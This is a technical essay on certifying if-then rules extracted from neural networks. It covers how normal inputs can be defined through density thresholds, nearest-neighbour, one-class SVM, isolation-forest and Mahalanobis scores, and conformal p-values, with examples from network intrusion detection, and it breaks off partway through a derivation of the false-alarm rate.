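# Certifying that rules extracted from neural networks stay within normal inputs: out-of-distribution detection and the limits of finite samples

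## What an extracted rule claims and what could be certified about it

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into if-then statements that a person can read. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) traces the research back to the late 1980s. Much recent work comes from network security, where operators hesitate to let a system block connections when they cannot see why it does so. An extraction method starts from a finite set of examples, but the rules it produces apply to every input that meets their conditions, and nobody has observed most of those inputs. Certifying a rule means giving a proof or a statistical bound for a precise claim about the inputs that meet its conditions, and stating the assumptions the proof or bound needs.

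Much of the difficulty in certifying an extracted rule comes from how its claim is worded. Networks learn from ordinary inputs and can output almost anything on strange ones, so a useful certificate has to define which inputs count as normal. The rest are called out-of-distribution (OOD), which roughly means that they do not come from the distribution behind the training data.

### Networks, samples and rules

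A neural network is a function N that takes a list of d numbers, called features, and returns one or more numbers. It computes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights and constants. In intrusion detection, an input is usually a flow, the record of one connection between two machines. Its features are statistics such as duration, number of packets and mean packet length.

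The training sample is a finite list of such inputs, usually assumed to be drawn independently from one distribution D, which determines how often each kind of input occurs. D is unknown, and we observe only the inputs drawn from it.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a statement φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input alone and ψ is a condition on the network's output. The rule applies to the network if the implication holds for every x in the input space, so a single input that satisfies φ but whose output violates ψ refutes it. Very often φ is a range for each of several features, so the inputs that satisfy it form a box, or an axis-aligned hyper-rectangle in more than three dimensions.

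Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *IDSForge*, give a readable example from an intrusion detection system. Their network takes one encrypted web connection, in which 14 packets went forward and packets averaged 512 bytes, and maps it to this rule:

430 ≤ mean packet length ≤ 610 and 9 ≤ forward packets ≤ 22 ⇒ normal

An engineer can read this rule and dispute it, but it covers far more flows than the one it came from. Even with lengths rounded to whole bytes, its two ranges allow 2,534 combinations. The system uses eight features per flow, and a rule omits the features it does not constrain, so the other six can take any value. For example, a flow of fourteen packets can match this rule whether it lasts half a second or nine hours.

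Systems normally combine many rules into a rule set and accept an input that matches at least one. Wurm names two desirable properties of a rule set, consistency and exhaustiveness. A set is consistent if some network could obey all its rules at once. For example, a rule that gives output 0 for x ≤ 0 is inconsistent with one that gives output 1 for x between −1 and 1, because they conflict at x = 0. A set is exhaustive if it determines the output for every input. Wurm proves that a finite, consistent set of range rules can be exhaustive for a ReLU network only if the network computes a constant. Rules can determine which class an input gets, but they will practically never determine the network's exact outputs.

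### Rules about normality and rules about a classifier

Some extracted rules describe where a detector sees normal data. *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from a detector trained only on normal traffic. The detector estimates a probability density f(x) and flags x as an anomaly when f(x) falls below a threshold. The extracted rules outline the region above the threshold. One condition requires a mean packet size above 101.68 bytes, which a flow from a denial-of-service attack fails because its mean is 57.33 bytes. A person can make sense of this, since such attacks flood the victim with small packets. On its own, though, the condition would admit packets of any size above the bound. *Genos* (2024), by several of the same researchers, compiles rules of this type for network switches, which can compare a number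 with a bound but do little else efficiently.

Other rules describe what a classifier outputs. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that imitates a trained model with a small decision tree. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is a rule. For example, one rule assigns a flow to the class Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak its memory, if the flow's longest reply packet exceeds about 12,000 bytes. Such a rule doesn't test whether the flow resembles the training data. Such rules can also describe text. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracts patterns from a language model, including one in which a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".

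What needs certifying depends on whether the network is itself the anomaly detector. If it is, and its own threshold defines the normal region, then "the network outputs normal everywhere in the box" and "the box lies inside the normal region" are the same claim. If the network is a classifier, a separate detector has to define normal, and one claim can be true without the other.

### Fidelity is a measurement on a sample

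A rule set that imitates the network's decisions is a surrogate. Its fidelity is the share of test inputs on which it and the network make the same decision. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that the fidelity of a single rule can be measured as precision, the share of inputs matching the rule that get the stated output.

Reported fidelity varies a lot. Fu and colleagues extracted surrogates from an autoencoder, a network that is trained to reproduce its input and flags any input it reproduces badly. Across three traffic datasets, surrogates from the best extraction method they tried matched the autoencoder on 92.8 to 94.8 percent of test flows, while those from Trustee, another extraction method, matched it on only 47 to 60 percent. Li and colleagues report fidelity above 0.99 for their own method in seven of twelve pairings of detector and dataset, and the lowest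 value was 0.896.

A rule can have high fidelity overall and still match the network poorly in some region, because fidelity is an average over a chosen set of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, shows that overall disagreement is the sum of the disagreements in each region, weighted by each region's share of the evaluation data, so a region with little of the data barely affects the total. In Burger's synthetic experiment, the mean squared difference between surrogate and model probabilities was 0.054 over whole neighbourhoods but 0.109 close to the points the surrogates were meant to explain.

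Fidelity also does not measure whether the network is right. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that matched a network closely and still predicted worse than plain linear models fitted to the data. Wurm observes that authors often use the word for agreement with the training data rather than with the network. Anyone given a certificate that cites fidelity should therefore ask which inputs it was measured on and what the rule was compared with.

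Exact agreement is possible in special cases. *NN2Rules* (2022) decomposes a network into a rule list with 100 percent fidelity, but the shorter list that a person would want to read has lower fidelity.

### Three claims a certificate might make

Let C be the set of inputs that match a rule, R the normal region, and P the rule's output condition. A certificate could establish any of the following.

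- Containment: every input in C lies in R.
- Agreement: for every input in both C and R, the network's output meets P.
- Mass coverage: a future normal input, drawn from D, matches some rule with at least a stated probability, say 95 percent.

These are easy to confuse, but an example with two features shows the difference. The horizontal axis is mean packet length, from 0 to 1,500 bytes, and the vertical axis is the number of forward packets. The normal region consists of two round patches, one spanning lengths from 200 to 600 bytes and the other from 900 to 1,300, each containing half of all normal flows. The network outputs "browsing" for every flow with a mean packet length below 500 bytes and "download" for every flow above that. The rule under test has the conclusion "browsing".

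A small box in the middle of the left patch, from 450 to 550 bytes, satisfies containment because it lies entirely inside the patch. It fails agreement because its right half is beyond the line, and it fails coverage because too few flows fall inside it.

If the box moves to the left edge of the picture, from 0 to 250 bytes, it barely overlaps the patch. Every normal flow inside it gets the output "browsing", so agreement holds. Most of the box is empty space outside the normal region, so containment fails, and coverage is still tiny.

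Finally, stretch the box over the whole picture. Coverage is perfect. Containment and agreement are both gone.

Each claim is easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying all three with one rule set is difficult. A box shrunk to a single normal input satisfies containment, a box with no normal inputs in it satisfies agreement because there is nothing to check, and a box that accepts everything satisfies coverage. In IDSForge, the rules are the detector rather than a surrogate for it, so agreement holds by definition. In tests on three datasets, the rules still rejected 0.10 to 0.50 percent of benign flows and let through 0.12 to 0.54 percent of attacks. Defining the normal region as the union of the boxes would make containment true by definition too, but would leave open whether that region corresponds to normal inputs.

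### "For all inputs" and "with high probability"

A certificate for agreement can be strong or weak. A strong certificate proves that no input in both C and R breaks P. A weaker one states that at most a fraction ε of future normal inputs that match the rule get a different output, and the procedure that produces it gives a false bound with probability at most δ. For example, if 300 fresh matching inputs all agree, a failure rate above 1 percent is implausible at the 95 percent confidence level, because 0.99 to the power 300 is about 0.049. This bound requires that the 300 inputs are drawn independently from D and were not used to build the rule. It allows for some failures and doesn't show where in the box they are.

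*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) is a tool that learns rules whose conditions concern neurons inside the network. A user can then either measure a rule's precision on held-out data or pass the rule to a solver, which looks for a proof that the rule holds for all inputs that satisfy its condition.

Containment is hard to test statistically because the worrying inputs, those inside the box but outside the normal region, almost never occur in normal traffic. Ten million normal flows could match the rule without any of them falling in that part of the box. To estimate how much of the box lies outside the normal region, a tester has to generate points inside it by some other scheme, such as uniform sampling, and the resulting percentage depends on that scheme. An attacker may choose inputs quite differently, so a proof of containment is much more useful than an estimated rate.

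Mass coverage is a probability, so a held-out sample is the natural way to measure it. The corresponding "for all" claim, that every point of R matches some rule, is stronger than most users need and requires an explicit description of R.

### Why neither the whole input space nor the test set is enough

If a rule is required to hold everywhere, rather than only within R, it can fail because of inputs that would never occur in practice, even if it holds on all real ones. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) trained a classifier on 10 by 10 pixel images of handwritten digits. They used a verifier to check whether the classifier's confidence always exceeded a set level when it output a particular digit. A verifier searches for a counterexample and proves the property if none can exist. When it searched all possible grey-scale images, it returned counterexamples that were meaningless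 noise. When a density model restricted the search to a narrow set of very typical images, the counterexamples looked like a 7 and an 8. The property failed in both searches, but only a failing image that resembles a digit helps a developer.

Meaningless inputs are common. Burger added Gaussian noise to records from a census dataset and found that about 73 percent of the results broke physical constraints, for example by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features did not lower this share. Two of the five features, capital gain and capital loss, are zero for most people, so symmetric noise pushes each below zero about half the time.

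*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out that a test covers one input vector, not the set of admissible inputs. Checking only the test set therefore leaves the space between test points unexamined, however close together they are. Gopinath and colleagues list three rules with 100 percent precision on training data. On held-out data, their precision was 100, 94.7 and 80 percent, with the lowest for a rule supported by only 54 training examples. The held-out data revealed these drops in precision, but it is also a finite set of points.

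Jacobs and colleagues examined a network that separates VPN traffic from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. Trustee extracted a decision tree that uses only three of those bytes and matched the network on every test case. They then altered these three bytes in the VPN samples to imitate other traffic. If the tree described the network correctly, the network would have misclassified all the altered samples, but its accuracy did not change. The network had other shortcuts available, which no unaltered test case could have revealed.

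A defender of the tree could argue that the altered samples are artificial and lie outside the normal region, where agreement guarantees nothing. That argument is weaker against the team's Heartbleed experiment, which used realistic attacks. The experiment tested a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) rather than a neural network, but the same reasoning applies. The team generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after the leak. Their longest reply packets were about as large as before, so the extracted rule would still label them "Heartbleed", but the forest misclassified all 1,000. Whether this refutes agreement depends on whether R includes such flows, and no one had defined R.

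The certifier has to define normal first, with a stated detector and threshold, because containment and agreement are meaningless without that definition. The next step is to calculate what the available samples can support. Then the rules can be extracted and the provable claims proved. Wurm shows that checking such rules is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so some proofs will never finish in practice. For those claims, the certifier has to rely on tests with fresh data and on a guard that checks each input against the normal region before any rule is applied.

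## Defining normal inputs by a density threshold

A certifier can define normal inputs by setting a threshold t on probability density. Suppose the training data come from a distribution D with density p, so the chance of an input landing in a small region around x is about p(x) times the region's volume. An input x counts as normal if p(x) ≥ t and as out-of-distribution otherwise. The set of normal inputs is called the density level set at t.

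A value of t means little by itself, so people choose a share q, say 95 percent, and look for the t at which the level set holds that share of the data. To estimate t, they compute p for every example in a calibration set of normal inputs kept out of training, then sort the results. With 1,000 examples and q = 0.95, t is roughly the 50th lowest value (conformal methods adjust this rank to allow for the finite sample).

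Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, point out that t depends on the units, which is a good reason to fix q instead. If an engineer records packet lengths in bits instead of bytes, every volume grows by a factor of eight and every density shrinks by the same factor. The old t would then give a different region, but q = 0.95 would still give the same one.

### The smallest region that holds a given share

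Many regions hold 95 percent of the data. For a standard Gaussian on a line, these include the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, with length 3.92, the interval from −1.75 to 2.33, with length 4.08, and everything above −1.645, which is infinitely long. The first interval is the density level set, and it is the shortest region that holds 95 percent. In higher dimensions, the level set likewise has the smallest volume.

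To see why, take a level set L that holds exactly q and any other set G that holds at least q, and remove the part they share. What remains of G must hold at least as much probability as what remains of L. But the density is below t everywhere in the remainder of G and at least t everywhere in the remainder of L, so G needs at least as much volume to hold it:

t · vol(G outside L) ≥ P(G outside L) ≥ P(L outside G) ≥ t · vol(L outside G)

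Dividing by t and adding back the shared part gives vol(G) ≥ vol(L).

*Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) states that this smallest set is unique and holds exactly the share q if the density is bounded and has no flat parts. Tabular data often lack a bounded density. In Burger's census records, for example, capital gain is mostly zero, and the density cannot be finite at a single value that has positive probability. For such features, a certifier can treat zero as a category and model a density only for the other values.

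Estimating p is hard in many dimensions because, without strong assumptions, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025, *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*). Scott and Nowak avoid estimating the density. They fix a family of candidate sets before looking at the data, then pick the smallest candidate that holds nearly 95 percent of the sample. With a million candidates and 100,000 samples, their bound guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the chosen set holds at least 93.1 percent of future inputs and is no larger than the smallest candidate that truly holds 95 percent. They try this with histograms and decision trees, whose cells are boxes, so the result is already close to a rule set. However, the chosen set can only be as tight as the best candidate in the family.

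### Models that supply the density

Most detectors do estimate p, or something that plays its role. A kernel estimate places a small bump on every training example and averages the bumps. A Gaussian mixture adds up a modest number of Gaussians, each with its own centre and shape. A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns data into standard Gaussian noise. Its density follows from

log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

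where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. VeriFlow, the density model that Abu Zaid and colleagues used to restrict a verifier's search, is a flow built for that purpose. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted data step by step, and integrating along the path from data to noise yields a log-density.

The choice of density model can greatly affect how well a detector works. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted several of these models to the same features from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random normal input as more normal than a random abnormal one, so guessing gives 0.5. On abnormal images that resemble the normal ones, the kernel estimate reached 0.60,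 the mixture 0.63, a single Gaussian 0.69 and the diffusion model 0.87.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is not a density, but a certifier can use it as a substitute by setting a threshold that 95 percent of normal inputs pass, which works for any score. The smallest-volume argument no longer applies, and the accepted region may include large areas where the autoencoder reproduces inputs well even though it was not trained on any data there.

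### When a density threshold is the best test

Small volume helps only if abnormal inputs are spread over the whole space. Let p be the density of normal inputs and r the density of abnormal ones. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the test that catches the most abnormal inputs at any given false-alarm rate flags x when the ratio r(x)/p(x) is large. If r equals a constant c over the region of possible inputs, the ratio is c/p(x), which is large exactly where p(x) is small, so a density threshold is the best possible test. Bishop showed this in the 1990s in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, and Järve and colleagues extend it by showing that density also gives the best possible AUROC under the same assumption.

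When abnormal inputs are uniformly distributed, the probability that one falls in the normal region is proportional to the region's volume, so the smallest region is the least likely to contain one.

Attackers do not choose inputs uniformly, and a test that assumes they do can catch substantially fewer abnormal inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and abnormal inputs follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio r/p rises with x, so the best test flags only large values. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it flags x above 1.645 and catches 64 percent of abnormal inputs. The density threshold flags both tails, beyond ±1.96, and catches 52 percent. Even with a perfect model of normal data, half of its false alarms come from the lower tail,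 where almost no abnormal inputs appear.

### Uniform in which coordinates?

Another problem with the uniformity assumption is that inputs that are uniform in one set of coordinates are usually not uniform in another. Suppose connection durations u follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second. The density e^(−u) is highest at zero, and the 95 percent level set runs from 0 to 3.0 seconds. If the engineer instead records the logarithm of the duration, a common preprocessing step that loses no information, the density becomes u·e^(−u), which peaks at one second, and the 95 percent level set runs from 0.042 to 4.8 seconds. A 10-millisecond connection, which was among the most normal in seconds, is abnormal on the logarithmic scale, while a four-second connection changes from abnormal to normal.

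Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, generalise this observation. An invertible change of coordinates f divides the density at each point by |det ∂f/∂x|, the factor by which f expands volume there. If that factor is the same everywhere, as when someone changes units or standardises each feature, the ranking of inputs by density stays the same. Otherwise the ranking can change almost arbitrarily. They prove that for any continuous positive score bounded away from zero, some invertible change of coordinates makes the new density equal to that score. The construction only needs to stretch one coordinate. Another choice of f makes the density constant, so no density threshold can separate some inputs from others.

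Mapping the data to a fixed, familiar distribution such as a standard Gaussian, as flows do, does not solve the problem either. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

Their argument assumes that a detector with perfect knowledge should give the same verdict whatever coordinates describe the input. A certifier can reject that principle and say that the coordinates are chosen deliberately and reflect knowledge about the problem. That seems a reasonable practice to me, but it only works if someone chooses the coordinates and defends the choice.

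They also suggest making the choice explicit by scoring inputs by the ratio of p to a background density that describes where abnormal inputs might fall. The expansion factor cancels in this ratio, so the score doesn't depend on the coordinates. A plain density threshold is the special case in which the background density is uniform in the chosen coordinates.

### Foreign images with high likelihood

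In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported the best-known failure of density thresholds. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to its own training images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for this pair of datasets, which means the house number had the higher likelihood in about 94 percent of comparisons with a CIFAR-10 image.

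Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some blame errors in the fitted model, others its attention to local pixel patterns that all photographs share. Another explanation works even for a perfect model. If P is the normal distribution and Q the abnormal one, the average log-likelihood of normal inputs exceeds that of abnormal inputs by

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

where the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is and the divergence KL measures how badly P describes data from Q. When the abnormal images are much simpler than the normal ones, H(Q) is far below H(P) and the whole expression can turn negative. Kim and colleagues show that under certain conditions this effect grows with the number of dimensions. When they compressed images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 photographs from house numbers rose from 0.08 to 0.35, which is still worse than guessing.

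Measuring density in a different space is a more promising remedy. Järve and colleagues measured it on the features inside a trained classifier instead of on pixels. The table compares the AUROC of their diffusion model's log-density with that of the best of six established detectors that use the same classifier.

| Normal images | Similar foreign images: density | Best of six | Distant foreign images: density | Best of six |
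|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

On CIFAR-10, the density comes close to the best detectors and now separates house numbers well from normal images (0.93). On ImageNet-200, a larger and more varied collection, it performs close to chance on similar images, and a single Gaussian does better, at 0.71. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. Working in feature space also complicates certification. If the classifier maps a strange input to ordinary features, that input counts as normal by definition. Any proof of containment must also account for the classifier's layers.

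Density thresholds have performed much better on tabular data. Kim and colleagues tested a simple normalizing flow with a plain likelihood threshold against 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest mean AUROC, 0.858, and fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where most of the other detectors did too. This is the best evidence that a density threshold is a sensible default for network flow records and similar tables. However, the researchers chose each detector's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, which requires labelled anomalies that a certifier may not have. They also attribute the good results partly to weak correlation between tabular features, but many features of a network flow are computed from the same packets and may correlate strongly.

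### Typical sets

Even without a foreign dataset, a high-density point can also be unlike nearly all samples. In a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the log-density at x is a constant minus |x|²/2, so it peaks at the centre. For a random sample, |x|² is the sum of 100 squared standard normal values. It averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so nearly all samples lie at a distance near 10 from the centre. The log-density at that distance is about 50 nats (units of the natural logarithm) lower than at the centre, so the centre is about 5 × 10²¹ times as dense. Fewer than one sample in ten trillion lies within distance 5 of the centre, because that region has so little volume.

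The 95 percent level set is a ball of radius 11.2 that includes this empty core. A rule about inputs whose features are all close to average would therefore pass a containment check, although the network has never seen such an input. Boxes that fit inside the ball can also miss almost all normal inputs. The largest cube centred in the ball allows each feature to range over ±1.12 and contains less than one normal input in ten trillion. With eight features, the corresponding cube contains about 24 percent of normal inputs.

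Nalisnick and colleagues responded with a test based on typical sets. For a single input, the typical set contains the points whose log-density is within ε of the average. In the Gaussian example, ε = 14 nats gives a shell between distances 8.5 and 11.3 from the center, which holds about 95 percent of samples and excludes the core.

The shell still contains many strange points. An input with one feature at 10 and the other 99 at zero has distance 10 and passes, although that one feature is ten standard deviations from the mean. The input whose features all equal 1 also passes, although the average of its features is 1 and the average for a random sample has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that typicality depends on which summary of the input one checks. The centre, for example, has a typical feature average even though its distance of zero is atypical. Typical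 sets also depend on the choice of coordinates, since they are defined through the density. On the tabular benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that the plain likelihood threshold beat the typicality test on every aggregate measure.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) proposes checking more than one summary. It sends each input through a flow and uses a goodness-of-fit test to check whether the output looks like Gaussian noise. Such a test can reject both strange points above, because 100 draws from a standard Gaussian are practically never all equal to 1, or all zero except one.

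### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of score. Someone who asks whether an input is out-of-distribution wants to know whether it came from a different source. By Bayes' rule, the answer depends on r(x)/p(x), where r is the density of inputs from the other source and p is the density of normal inputs. A model of normal data provides no information about r. Detectors built on classifiers are even less suited to the question, because they measure whether the classifier's features are unusual or its prediction is uncertain.

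In their experiments, a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and a standard distance-based detector separated dogs from the normal images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Across 14 large image models and three foreign datasets, a threshold on the classifier's confidence that accepted 95 percent of normal images also accepted 66.5 percent of foreign ones. Detection improved slowly with model size. Training on examples of outliers improved detection on most of the datasets tested, but lowered the network's accuracy on altered versions of normal images by more than 10 percentage points.

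A density model that fits normal data less well can be better at detecting abnormal inputs. Researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture to image features, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the mixture's estimated shape, step by step, with a sphere. Detection steadily improved as the fit got worse. They also describe a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed could rate any dog as 100 times more suspicious than any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect aeroplanes.

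Some bad results in this field have a simpler explanation. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326 on a document benchmark to a mistake in its construction. Memos, the supposedly foreign class, were in the detector's training data. Removing them and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. The same could happen in intrusion detection if the traffic used to define normal contains unnoticed attacks. But this does little to rebut the critique, because in 19 settings without the mistake, a classifier that was shown the foreign examples still separated them from normal data better than any detector that had seen only normal data, as the critique predicts.

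A better reply is to accept the argument and make a weaker claim. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves distinguish OOD detection from anomaly detection, which identifies inputs in sparse regions whatever their source. A containment certificate needs only a definition of the kind used in anomaly detection. A rule can lie inside a region that holds a known share of normal data whether or not that region excludes attacks. The critique does defeat any further claim that inputs inside the region must be benign or that the network's outputs for them must be correct. Those claims need evidence about actual attacks.

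### Choosing and recording the definition

The certifier should first choose the space in which to measure density, because this choice encodes the assumption about abnormal inputs. For each feature, the certifier can ask which scale would spread abnormal values roughly evenly. If a connection of 10 milliseconds is as suspicious as one of several minutes, durations belong on a logarithmic scale. If the answer is unclear, the certifier can fit the density on both a linear and a logarithmic scale and count the inputs that are normal under only one of the two definitions. A rule's certificate depends on the choice of scale if the rule's box stays inside the normal region on only one of them.

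The experiment with the degraded mixture shows that a better fit to normal data is not enough reason to prefer one model to another. Comparing models on known attacks that were kept out of every earlier step is more relevant. The certifier should also check that the points of highest density are physically possible and have some real examples nearby. For containment proofs, a simpler density that a verifier can handle may be more useful than a slightly more accurate one.

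The certificate leaves out a share 1 − q of normal inputs. At q = 0.95, on a computer network that carries ten million normal flows a day, it leaves out about 500,000 of them. Raising q to 0.999 cuts this to 10,000, but then a calibration set of 10,000 flows has only about ten examples below the threshold, which makes the threshold's position uncertain.

A usable record might list eight named features, with duration on a logarithmic scale and all eight standardised using the stored means and standard deviations. It might then specify a normalising flow with stored weights as the density model, and class an input as normal if its log-density is at least −14.2, the value that 99 percent of 50,000 held-out traffic flows from March exceeded. The record should also give the software version and the treatment of zeros and missing values, since each can move the boundary. The certifier has to fix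 all of this before extracting any rules, because otherwise they could easily lower the threshold until a rule they favour covers only inputs classed as normal.

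## Defining normal inputs by comparison with a sample

A certifier who doesn't trust any density model can use a novelty test, which compares each new input directly with a sample of normal ones. The test gives each input x a score a(x) that rises as x looks less like the training examples. The inputs that score at or below a threshold form the normal region, so the choice of score determines the region's shape. The certifier sets the threshold on a separate calibration set, and this calibration determines how many normal inputs fall outside the region.

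### Four scores and their regions

The simplest score is the distance from x to its k-th nearest training example. With k = 1 and threshold r, the normal region is the union of balls of radius r around the training examples. With k = 5, an input must lie within r of at least five examples to count as normal, so one stray example no longer makes its surroundings normal. The ball around x that just reaches the k-th neighbour contains k of the m training examples, which suggests a density of about k/(m × volume of the ball). A larger distance therefore means a lower estimated density.

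As with density thresholds, the result depends on the units, so a difference of 100 bytes in packet length outweighs a difference of 50 packets unless the certifier standardises the features first. Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows. *SupLID* (Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) therefore uses the rate at which the number of neighbours grows with distance from x. If the data near x lie on a two-dimensional sheet, doubling the radius captures about four times as many neighbours, however many features there are. The number of neighbours grows roughly as the radius to the power 2, and this exponent is the local intrinsic dimension. It is estimated from the distances to the nearest neighbours, and unusually high values tend to mark outliers.

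A one-class support vector machine (SVM), the method of Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, usually keeps only some of the training examples. It relies on a kernel K(x, x′), typically a Gaussian bump that equals 1 when two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. An input is normal if

w₁K(x₁, x) + … + wₘK(xₘ, x) ≥ ρ

so the region is wherever a weighted sum of bumps rises above the level ρ, and it can have several separate pieces. Training chooses the weights and ρ. The weights must sum to 1 and none may exceed 1/(νm), where ν is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks.

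Under those two constraints, every training example outside the region receives the maximum weight, 1/(νm), and the weights sum to 1, so at most νm examples can lie outside. The examples with non-zero weight are called support vectors, and there must be at least νm of them for the sum to reach 1. With 10,000 examples and ν = 0.01, at most 100 examples lie outside the region and at least 100 are support vectors. scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM*, a common implementation, sets ν to 0.5 by default, which allows the region to exclude up to half of the normal training data. The limit on exclusions applies only to training examples. If the bumps are narrow, the region fits tightly around those examples and may exclude far more than a share ν of future normal inputs.

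*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) instead measures how easy an input is to separate from the rest. Each tree in the forest takes a small random subsample, picks a random feature and a random cut between that feature's lowest and highest values, and repeats this on both sides until every example is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. An unusual input tends to end up alone after few cuts. The *IsolationForest* implementation in the machine-learning toolkit Weka uses 100 trees and 256 examples per tree by default. The usual score is 2 to the power −h/c, where h is the average number of cuts and c is the average expected for a subsample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 examples. An input that averages 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that averages 4 cuts scores 0.76.

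Since each cut involves a single feature, the forest's normal region is a union of boxes, which seems well suited to rule extraction, but some of the boxes can be infinitely large. No cut lies beyond the largest training value of a feature, so raising the feature past that value changes no comparison and leaves the score the same. If the forest accepts a connection that lasts as long as the longest one in the training sample, it also accepts an otherwise identical connection that lasts a year. A certifier can fix this by adding upper and lower limits for each feature.

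Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proves that with large samples an isolation forest detects the support of the distribution, roughly the region where data occur. The method still works when the training data contain a few scattered anomalies, but it misses anomalies that form a dense cluster. In intrusion detection, a few unnoticed attacks in the training traffic would therefore do little harm, but a large number of nearly identical attack flows would look normal.

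The Mahalanobis score takes correlations into account. It uses the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the training data:

a(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The normal region is an ellipsoid, stretched along the directions where normal data vary most. Suppose two standardised features, such as packet count and total bytes, have a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their scores are 4.2 and 80. If the data are Gaussian, 99 percent of them score below 9.2, so the first point is normal and the second is far outside the normal region. A rule that lets each feature range from −2 to 2 would match both points.

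For a classifier, people often compute this score on the features in the network's last hidden layer, with a separate mean for each class, and take the lowest score over the classes. The region that counts as normal is then a union of ellipsoids in feature space. Li, Lu and colleagues used this version in the experiment where dogs were almost indistinguishable from cats.

### Conformal p-values

Any of these scores can be turned into a test with a known false-alarm rate. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the scores of n calibration inputs. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

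p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as a(x)) / (n + 1)

and the test flags x when p(x) ≤ α. If x is normal, the probability of a flag is at most α, whatever the distribution D and however bad the score.

The proof assumes only that the n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The scores are exchangeable if all n + 1 inputs are independent draws from D and the certifier chose the score function without using any of them.

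Let j be α(n + 1) rounded down. Call a score extreme if at most j of the n + 1 scores, including itself, are at least as large as it. Then p(x) ≤ α exactly when the new score is extreme. At most j scores can be extreme, because every extreme score is at least as large as the smallest extreme one. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places, so it is extreme with probability at most j/(n + 1), which is at most α. The argument also covers ties, which are common with isolation forests because every point in a box gets the same score.

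Suppose n = 999 and α = 0.01. Then p(x) ≤ 0.01 means that 1 plus the count is at most 10. At most 9 calibration scores can therefore be at least as large as the score of x, so the test flags x when its score exceeds the tenth-largest calibration score. Without ties, a normal input exceeds this threshold with probability 10/1,000, or exactly 1 percent.

The calibration inputs must be separate from the training examples. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so calibrating on them would make nearly every new input look extreme.

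### The false-alarm rate for one calibration set

The 1 percent is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a certifier usually has just one, and its threshold may be too low or too high. To see by how much, suppose the scores vary continuously. For each calibration score, consider the probability that a fresh normal input scores higher. These 999 probabilities behave like independent random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Since the threshold is the tenth-largest score, the test's false-alarm rate is the tenth-smallest of these numbers. For that number to equal u, nine of the others must lie below u and 989 above it, so its density is proportional to

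u⁹(1 − u)⁹⁸⁹

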